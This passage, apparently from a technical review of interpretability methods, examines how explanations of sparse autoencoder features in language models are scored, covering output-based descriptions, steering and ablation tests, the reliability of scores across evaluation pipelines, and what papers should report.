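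One feature in layer 32 fits this pattern. When Paulo and colleagues strengthened it, the model wrote words associated with reputation. The feature fires where such a word is likely to come next, as it might after "the scandal damaged the firm's". These passages have no simple property in common, so an explainer would have to work out how the model predicts the next word. The feature's detection score is only 0.6, and a researcher who relied on that score would probably dismiss the feature.

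Delphi's standard explainer is likely to miss such features because, as *automating interpretability with agents 2* points out, it doesn't use the tokens a feature promotes.

### Descriptions drawn from a feature's outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compared the usual descriptions with two kinds based on outputs. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. This doesn't require running the model. TokenChange strengthens the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the list.

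Each description was tested in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the studied model wrote three sets of 12 short texts, one with the feature strengthened and one for each of two other random features. GPT-4o mini had to choose the set that matched the description, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

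The table gives the pass rates for SAE features from Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and updates.

| Description based on | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| VocabProj | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three, in one prompt | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| All three, written separately and joined | 57.7% | 66.9% |

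The usual descriptions did best of the three single methods on inputs and worst on outputs. Combining the sources helped on both tests. (The input rates are better than they look, because a description also fails if the feature is silent on all ten sentences.)

The output test may favour descriptions based on outputs. Strengthening a feature often makes the model write the same tokens the explainer was given, so the judge can sometimes succeed by matching words.

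The results for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are direct evidence that simulation scores don't measure effects. Another research group had written several explanations for each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. The chosen explanations passed the input test 89.8% of the time but the output test only 39.0% of the time, not far above chance. The low output score may be partly due to the neurons themselves, since even the best method on that test reached only 45.8%.

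Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 SAE features. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, such as elections and years, and in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description. In the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation. These figures probably overstate how often the two agree, because the sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

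Descriptions based on outputs can help find inputs for features that never fired in a study's sample. Prompts built from such descriptions and token lists activated 62% of these features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, but only 9% of those in another part of the model. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a single token after the start-of-text marker, so it is unclear whether the features would fire in ordinary text.

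### Choosing features for steering

Many researchers want explanations so that they can steer a model, which means strengthening a feature to push the model's writing towards a concept. FADE's faithfulness measure tests this use. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined whether the features that seem to match a concept, judging by the inputs that activate them, are the ones that steer well.

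The input and output scores both use the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, found as in VocabProj. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score is high if strengthening the feature makes a token on the list much more likely. Among thousands of features from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few features had both.

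Two of their examples each score high on one measure and near zero on the other. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost 0. It had no clear effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

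The "primary" feature does have a causal effect, however. It seems to mark the current word as "primary" for later layers, and "school" is a natural continuation. A researcher who knew when the feature fires could have predicted this effect by asking what usually comes next. The "hair" feature's input score of 0 means only that the feature fires most strongly on other words. Those inputs might still be easy to describe, such as "her" before "hair".

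Arad and colleagues then tested steering on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates whether the steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The maximum score is 2. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

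*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared the average SAEBench interpretability score and AxBench steering score of each of 90 SAEs trained on three models. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relation was clear only for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token.

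The researchers then repeated the comparison using only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved, but its correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. That goes too far, because the interpretability score was still an average for the whole SAE, while the steering score now came from a small selection of its features. To support the conclusion, they would need to compare each selected feature's interpretability score with how well it steers.

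A low steering score can also result from either a feature that steers poorly or a wrong description, since the target concept comes from the description. If the description is "political events" and the feature reliably makes the model write "year", the judge will give 0 for the concept. In AxBench, a 0 on any of the three ratings makes the total 0. The feature would then look useless for steering, although only its description is wrong.

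In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took vectors that steer Gemma 2 2B towards 950 concepts and broke them down into SAE features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. So a direction that steers towards a concept seldom consists mainly of the SAE features assigned to that concept.

### Switching features off

Steering pushes a feature beyond its usual range, so switching the feature off where it normally fires is a more direct test of whether it matters in ordinary use. Liu and Deng (2026) did this in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* for features whose directions promote a coherent set of tokens, such as "trust" and "distrust". They compared each feature with another that fired at the same position but lacked such a set.

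Switching off a feature of the first kind changed its top token's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For the comparison features, it was only 0.02 to 0.13. In Gemma 2, only about a quarter of features promoted a coherent set of tokens by Liu and Deng's cutoffs, so a list of promoted tokens may describe most features poorly. The other features may still matter, for example by changing which earlier words the next layer attends to.

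In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera tested 89 candidate features of GPT-2 small on a standard task, which is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Six of the features each had a statistically reliable effect when switched off. The other 83 may have had small effects that the test missed. Five of the six features with a reliable effect had published interpretations that fit the task, so a feature's description can agree with its effect.

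They also agreed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026). The researchers edited driving images by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian. Features that responded more strongly to an edit also tended to increase braking more when strengthened. As in the firing-based ranking by Huang and colleagues, the researchers observed the features on the same kind of input whose consequences they then tested. A general label written from random web text is probably a weaker guide to what a feature does in a particular task.

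### Judges in intervention tests

Most intervention scores still depend on a judge. When Arad and colleagues repeated AxBench's steering test without selecting features, they got 0.387 in layer 31, whereas AxBench had reported 0.140. They suggest that the cause was either a different sample of instructions or instability in the language model that rates the texts. That difference of 0.247 is about three times the gain of 0.083 from selecting features in that layer, so a steering score from one study is a poor baseline for another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call their output test "fairly noisy".

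In intervention scoring, Llama 3.1 8B is both explainer and judge, so a misreading it makes in both roles could raise this score too. Huang and colleagues avoided using a judge at the final step by swapping activations, and Liu and Deng did so by measuring the change in a token's score. But both methods work only if the researcher can specify the effect in advance as a particular answer or token. A description like "words associated with reputation" is too loose, so someone has to decide which words count.

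An accurate description of a feature's main effect may also leave out other effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) reports that the same intervention can have different effects in different contexts and disturb unrelated features. Intervention scoring would miss much of this, because the judge sees only eight new tokens per prompt and all the prompts come from passages where the feature already fires.

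## Comparing scores across studies

If one paper reports an average detection score of 0.80 for dictionary A and another reports 0.76 for dictionary B, the two averages don't show which dictionary is better. A's features may be easier to explain, but the first paper may also have used easier distractors, a different judge or only the strongest activating examples. Any of these choices can change a score by more than 0.04.

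### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when a researcher changes one part of the pipeline and leaves the rest alone. They used dictionaries for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model for which they trained the SAEs themselves. Most experiments covered about 250 features and drew on 10,000 passages of 32 tokens per corpus. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout and usually also the explainer. The scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and *FADE*'s purity. They varied four parts:

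- **Corpus:** the Pile (the SAEs' training text), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from a feature's 100 strongest.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original explanation or one of three rewordings with the same meaning, all scored on the same passages.

They summarised each experiment with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

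$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' true scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the pipeline changes. The ICC is 0.5 if the two variances are equal and 1 if every feature keeps its score. By a common convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor.

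| Part varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
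| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly affects its simulation or detection score, but a feature's simulation score barely carries over to a new draw. Differences in wording can't be the main reason for this. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore suspect that the test passages cause the variation, and they warn that similar explanations don't guarantee similar scores.

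Different explanations of the same feature can also get similar scores. An Apertus feature had the explanation "Headings, titles, or introductory sections" on the Pile and one about assembly language on GitHub code. The detection scores were 0.60 for the first and 0.65 for the second.

Low reliability across corpora isn't always a fault. A feature may have a clear meaning in one kind of text and a vaguer one in another, or it may not fire there at all. Of the 258 Pythia features that fired in the Pile sample, only 190 fired in all four corpora. But van der Ben and colleagues report that reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4. Both are general collections, so specialisation is a less likely explanation there.

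A low ICC can also mean that the features barely differ on the test. In the draw experiment, detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 across features. With ten activating passages and ten distractors, one changed answer moves a score by 0.05, so a little noise can reorder the features.

### A shift that all features share

The simulation scores have another problem, which shows up in the averages for each draw.

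| Average simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |
| Difference | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.063 | −0.004 | 0.004 |

The average scores from different draws range over more than half a point, and the draws fall in the same order on both models. Independent noise in each feature's score would hardly move averages over 239 Pythia features and 159 Apertus features, so something in the set-up must shift most features together. One possible cause is that the program picks the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 passages, so that each draw has its own mix of strong and weaker activations for all features.

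A shared shift matters because van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way ICC for draws, and this statistic counts the shift as disagreement between features. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, compare three versions of the ICC. The one-way version assumes no shift, the absolute-agreement version allows for a shift and counts it against reliability, and the consistency version excludes it.

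Suppose three features score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in one draw and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the next. Every feature gains 0.3, so their order stays the same. The one-way ICC is −0.38, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.18 and the consistency ICC is 1. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three, and call the one-way ICC misleading when the consistency ICC is clearly higher than the absolute-agreement ICC.

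The published figures are enough for a rough correction. With $k$ draws, the one-way ICC comes out at about

$$\frac{k\sigma_r^2 - \sigma_c^2}{k(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2) + (k-1)\sigma_c^2}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between features, $\sigma_c^2$ the variance of the shared shift and $\sigma_v^2$ the remaining noise. On Pythia, the five averages give $\sigma_c^2 \approx 0.057$, and the spread within each draw gives $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2 \approx 0.072$. Since the one-way ICC is −0.021, $\sigma_r^2$ must be about 0.009. The consistency ICC, $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2)$, is then about 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.04 for Apertus.

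A shared shift can produce negative values without changing any ranking, so van der Ben and colleagues go too far when they read the negative values as rankings "less consistent than chance". Their main finding, that a feature's simulation score in one draw predicts its score in the next very poorly, holds even without the shift.

### Whether the same features come out on top

Researchers often use scores to pick a few features for closer study, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared the lists of top-scoring features. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the top $k$ features under two conditions, their Jaccard overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either:

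$$J = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}, \qquad J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J}{J_{\text{chance}}}$$

Two random lists of ten from $N$ = 250 features would have an overlap of about 0.02. A lift of 1 means that the real lists agree no better than random ones.

Across draws, the lift for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so two lists of ten shared less than one feature on average. Because a shift shared by all the scores would not change the lift, these results confirm that the rankings themselves are unstable. Across paraphrases, the lift for detection on Pythia was 42.87, equivalent to two lists of ten sharing nine features.

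A good ICC doesn't guarantee a stable list. The explainer experiment compares only two conditions, so readers can calculate from the lift how many features the two lists shared.

| Features shared by both explainers' top tens | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Apertus | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Detection had the highest ICC across explainers on both models, yet its two top-ten lists for Pythia shared only one feature. Ties may be part of the reason. Scores come in steps of 0.05, so many features probably tie near the top, and small changes or arbitrary tie-breaking decide which ten make the list.

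### Pipeline and architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE designs per model to compare the pipeline with the dictionaries. The designs were a standard SAE with ReLU; BatchTopK, which keeps the largest coefficients across a batch of tokens; and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. They then fitted a statistical model in which each choice adds its own random amount to a score, and estimated how much variance each choice contributes.

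| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia, detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia, purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus, simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus, detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
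| Apertus, fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Apertus, purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

For simulation on Pythia, the paper's main text gives 59% for the draw and less than 7% for architecture, while its table gives 50% and 2%. The draw matters far more than architecture in both.

The percentages in each row add up to about 100% without any share for differences between features, so they are shares of the variance that the five choices cause, not of all variance. They also depend on which alternatives a study tries. Leaving out GitHub code would probably lower the corpus share, and adding a very poor SAE design would raise the architecture share.

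The shares also don't directly show how far off a comparison of two averages would be, because noise that differs from feature to feature mostly cancels in an average over 250 features, while a shared shift doesn't. For detection on Pythia, the averages for the five draws lie between 0.611 and 0.629, so the choice of draw would make little difference to a comparison of averages. For simulation, the range across draws is 0.65, about four times the 0.15 gap between the best and worst architectures.

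Architecture may also matter more on Apertus than van der Ben and colleagues conclude. They measure differences with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and describe all the effects on Apertus as small. Average detection scores there were 0.700 for BatchTopK and 0.619 for Matryoshka, with standard deviations of 0.152 and 0.055. If the two groups were of similar size, $d$ is about 0.7, which is closer to a large effect than a small one. The ranking of the designs also changes between models, with Matryoshka having the lowest simulation score of the three on Pythia and the highest on Apertus.

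### What the experiments leave open

The most important limit is that Gemini Flash was the only judge, so the experiments don't show how much of the variance between published studies comes from the judge. Another judge might make some scores more reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tested only one layer per model and 100 to 267 features per condition. They also didn't vary the type of distractor or the way the program builds test items.

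Two of the four tasks, simulation and fuzzing, may not be typical. The simulation prompt calls for one number per *text*, although the paper describes the score as a correlation over tokens. A correlation over a handful of texts would be much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens. Average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, compared with medians of around 0.76 in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. If the judge could barely do the task, fuzzing would look unreliable whatever part of the pipeline varied. The results are therefore weak evidence against fuzzing in other pipelines.

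The paraphrase results have a smaller gap. Gemini Flash wrote the rewordings that it later judged, which might make them unusually easy for it to recognise as equivalent. As a check, van der Ben and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the paraphrases instead. On Pythia, the ICC changed from 0.86 to 0.80 for simulation, from 0.82 to 0.87 for detection, from 0.24 to 0.33 for fuzzing and from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity. The robustness of simulation and detection to rewording therefore doesn't seem to depend on using one model for both jobs. (They also conclude that Gemini's paraphrases give more stable rankings on every score, but the rankings they list for Gemini match those for Apertus, not Pythia.)

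The averages also show how hard comparison is. In four experiments, Gemini Flash explained features of the same Apertus dictionary from the Pile, apparently with the same settings, but the average simulation scores were 0.49, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.67. The experiments used different random samples of features, but chance is unlikely to produce a gap of 0.14 or more with samples of this size, so some other setting probably differed.

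### The audit of SAEBench

Scores look much more stable in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin's audit of SAEBench. Chanin scored a Gemma Scope dictionary of 65,000 features five times, changing only the random seed. The interpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.004. For two dictionaries scored once each, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

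$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s \approx 0.016$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores contain noise. The value from the $t$ distribution, 2.78, replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

Each run normally picks a new random sample of 1,000 features. When Chanin kept the features fixed, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, so the choice of features caused most of the noise for this dictionary. But for a dictionary from Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell only from 0.004 to 0.003.

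These results are compatible with those of van der Ben and colleagues, who followed single features through changing pipelines. Chanin averaged over 1,000 features and kept the corpus, judge, prompt and item construction the same. The threshold of 0.016 therefore applies only to comparisons between two dictionaries scored with the same pipeline.

Under that condition, different research groups can get similar scores for the same dictionary. SAEBench's developers published a score of 0.828 for a smaller Gemma Scope dictionary, and Chanin got 0.820. But in another part of the audit, which used 200 features instead of 1,000, the same dictionary averaged only 0.790. Chanin attributes the lower scores in that part to the reduced set-up. A smaller sample should make an average noisier but not systematically lower, so something else may also have changed.

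A repeatable score can still fail to separate dictionaries. Chanin trained four clearly different dictionaries, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them at 28 checkpoints during training. The spread between the dictionaries' average interpretability scores was 1.8 times the typical fluctuation between checkpoints, compared with 14.2 times for reconstruction error. Chanin says that when this ratio is below 2, picking a winner from one checkpoint is like flipping a coin. That seems too pessimistic, because at a ratio of 1.8, one checkpoint would rank a typical pair correctly about 84% of the time if both the differences and the fluctuations are roughly normal.

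The test was harder with four similar Matryoshka variants, each trained from three random seeds. The choice of variant explained 16% of the variance in interpretability scores, the training seed 11%, and fluctuation during training 72%. Pure noise would give the variant a share above 10% about one time in 50, so there is some evidence of a real difference. But the best variant was not the same for all three seeds. To claim that one design is better, a researcher needs several trained dictionaries of each, because scoring one dictionary repeatedly can't show how much the training seed affects the score.

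### Rescoring under one pipeline

The simplest remedy is to rescore both dictionaries with the same judge, prompt, corpus and rules for choosing passages. In the opening example, A scored 0.80 under the first paper's pipeline, P, and B scored 0.76 under the second paper's pipeline, Q. If a researcher rescored B under P and got 0.82, B would rank above A under P.

| | Pipeline P | Pipeline Q |
|---|---|---|
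| Dictionary A | 0.80 | not scored |
| Dictionary B | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The published gap of 0.04 in A's favour splits into two parts:

$$0.80 - 0.76 = (0.80 - 0.82) + (0.82 - 0.76) = -0.02 + 0.06$$

Under the same pipeline, A is 0.02 behind. The change of pipeline is worth 0.06 to B, which was enough to hide this.

Whether B's lead is distinguishable from chance depends on the number of features scored. With 500 from each dictionary and the standard deviation of 0.14 assumed earlier, the 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.003 to 0.037. With 100 from each, it runs from −0.02 to 0.06, so B may not be ahead.

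The empty cell, A's score under Q, could also affect the comparison. If A scored 0.74 under Q, B would lead by 0.02 under both pipelines. If A scored 0.79, A would lead under Q and B under P, and the researcher would have to ask what each pipeline tests. For example, if P used random distractors and Q used hard ones, B's explanations would be better at picking out the general topic and A's would be better at excluding near misses.

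Two explanations of the same feature can share every test item. Features from different dictionaries fire on different passages, so a comparison between dictionaries can't share every item, but it can use the same corpus, pool of random passages and selection rules for both.

### Anchor features

Rescoring is impossible if the second paper didn't release its dictionary. Educational testing has a related problem when two groups of students take different exams. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes the usual solution, linking the two scales through anchors, which are either questions that appear in both exams or people who take both. For explanation scores, the equivalent is a public set of features and their explanations that every study scores with its own pipeline.

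Suppose 100 anchor features average 0.78 under P and 0.73 under Q. The estimated shift is 0.05, so B's 0.76 under Q corresponds to about 0.81 under P. If the shift varies between anchors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of its average is 0.01. B's estimated lead over A is also 0.01, which is too small to show that B scores higher, even before allowing for sampling error in A's and B's own scores.

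This estimate assumes that changing the pipeline affects the scores of B's features in the same way as the anchors' scores. Anchors that all fire on single words would be poor predictors of the effect on a dictionary full of abstract features. The anchors should therefore cover a range of layers, firing rates and kinds of feature.

The individual shifts are also worth examining. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does this for benchmarks translated from English. It uses the most stable questions as anchors to align the difficulty scales of two languages, then tests which of the remaining questions have become harder or easier relative to the anchors. This separates a shift that affects the whole test from one concentrated in certain questions.

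A study could score the same features with two pipelines and check whether the shift in score varies across features by more than chance. With 100 activating examples and 100 distractors per feature, chance alone would give the shifts a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the observed standard deviation is 0.10, most of the variation is real, and adding one constant to all of one pipeline's scores won't make them comparable with the other's.

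### Floors and ceilings

A score is also easier to interpret if readers know the lowest and highest values that the pipeline would plausibly give. Shuffled explanations provide a floor. A ceiling can come from artificial features whose correct description is known because a program defines them, for example "fires on 'stop' directly after 'don't'". The judge gets the exact rule, so any lost points come from the judge or the test. If $f$ is the floor and $c$ the ceiling, the rescaled score is

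$$s' = \frac{s - f}{c - f}$$

In SAEBench, for instance, the floor is well above 0.5, since even a judge that accepts nothing gets about 0.71. Chanin scored a dictionary with random weights and got 0.694, when the trained one got 0.790. With a floor of 0.70 and a ceiling of 1, a SAEBench score of 0.84 becomes 0.47. A balanced accuracy of 0.84, with a floor of 0.5, becomes 0.68. (A random dictionary isn't the same control as shuffled explanations, but here it gives a similar floor.)

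Rescaling works well if judges differ only in how often they guess, because guessing shrinks every score's distance from the floor, including the ceiling's, by the same proportion. It works less well if the artificial features used to set the ceiling are too easy. A weak judge may apply "the word 'papers'" perfectly but struggle with "sarcastic praise", so a ceiling based on the first would be too high for the second.

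Rescaling scores can't correct for a change of distractors, because the change lowers some features' scores more than others. For example, one feature fires on every "papers" and has the explanation "the word 'papers'", while the "don't stop" neuron has the overly broad explanation "the word 'stop'". The judge follows both explanations exactly.

| | Random distractors | Hard distractors with the same word |
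|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanation (floor) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "the word 'papers'" | 1.0 | 1.0, as no such distractors exist |
| "the word 'stop'" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Exact description (ceiling) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The floor and ceiling are the same in both columns, so rescaling affects both columns the same way. After rescaling, "the word 'stop'" still falls from 1 to 0 and "the word 'papers'" stays at 1. No other formula could convert the random test's scores into the other column's, because both explanations score 1.0 on the random test and the formula would have to turn that score into 1.0 for one and 0.5 for the other.

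The same is true of averages. Suppose 80% of dictionary A's features are like "papers" and 20% are like "stop", while dictionary B's are split evenly. Both dictionaries average 1.0 on random distractors, but on hard ones A averages 0.90 and B averages 0.75. Finding that difference requires a new test with hard distractors.

### Several draws and paired differences

Adding features doesn't reduce a shift that affects all of them, so a study also needs several draws. The simulation averages from van der Ben and colleagues show the benefit of using the same draws on both sides of a comparison. The overall averages for Pythia and Apertus differ by 0.037. If a researcher treats the five averages for Pythia and the five for Apertus as unrelated, the standard error of that difference is 0.14, which is too large to tell which model scores higher.

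But the shifts were nearly the same on both models, so subtracting the Apertus average from the Pythia average within each draw cancels most of the shift. The mean of the five differences has a standard error of only 0.015, and its 95% interval runs from −0.006 to 0.080. This still doesn't establish a difference between the models, but it rules out a large one.

Pairing also helps when a study compares two explainers, judges or pipelines on the same features. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.14 across features and correlate at 0.8 between the two conditions, the standard error of the average difference for 100 features is 0.009. It would be 0.020 with a separate sample of 100 features for each condition. The paper should report the interval for the difference, because readers can't work it out from the two conditions' intervals.

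### What a paper should report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for researchers to run before interpreting a difference between scores. Researchers repeat the scoring several times while varying one part of the pipeline, preferably the draw, because that takes the fewest resources. A score passes if its intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the lift for its top features is at least 2.

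The second threshold is too lenient. With 250 features and lists of ten, two lists with a lift of 2 share about 0.8 features on average. A researcher who plans to study the top ten would want far more overlap. Both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the ICC should also be reported, so that readers can see whether the scores shifted together.

Their Minimum Reporting Checklist has five fields. It leaves out several choices that earlier sections found to affect scores, and the table adds them.

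| Field | What to report | In the original checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | name, size and type of text | yes |
| Sampling | number of activating examples and how the program selects them | yes |
| Draws | number of independent draws, with a single draw stated as a limitation | yes |
| Explainer | model name and version | yes |
| Stability | ICC, lift or both | yes |
| Judge | model, version, numerical precision, prompt, items per prompt and treatment of unreadable replies | no |
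| Distractors | number, source, and separate scores for random and hard ones | no |
| Item construction | window length, position of the peak, rule for marking tokens and order of items | no |
| Statistic | formula, and floor and ceiling on the same items | no |
| Excluded features | share of the dictionary left out and the reason | no |

The checklist includes the explainer's version, so the judge is its most surprising omission. Van der Ben and colleagues call their judge only "Gemini Flash" and cite the report on Gemini 1.5. Different versions can give different scores, so someone who repeats the experiment with a later Flash model couldn't tell whether the change of judge caused a different result.

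Chen asks researchers to report the best rule that doesn't use the explanation beside each score. This is a useful addition to a written description of how the items were constructed, which can easily miss a cue that the code creates by accident.

Readers can use a complete checklist to see which choices differ between two studies, but to measure how much each choice matters, they need the test items, marks, explanations and individual verdicts. With these files, another group can run a new judge on the old items or recalculate the scores with a different formula. If the dictionary is also public, the group can build new items with different distractors and fill in the missing cells of a comparison like the one between A and B.
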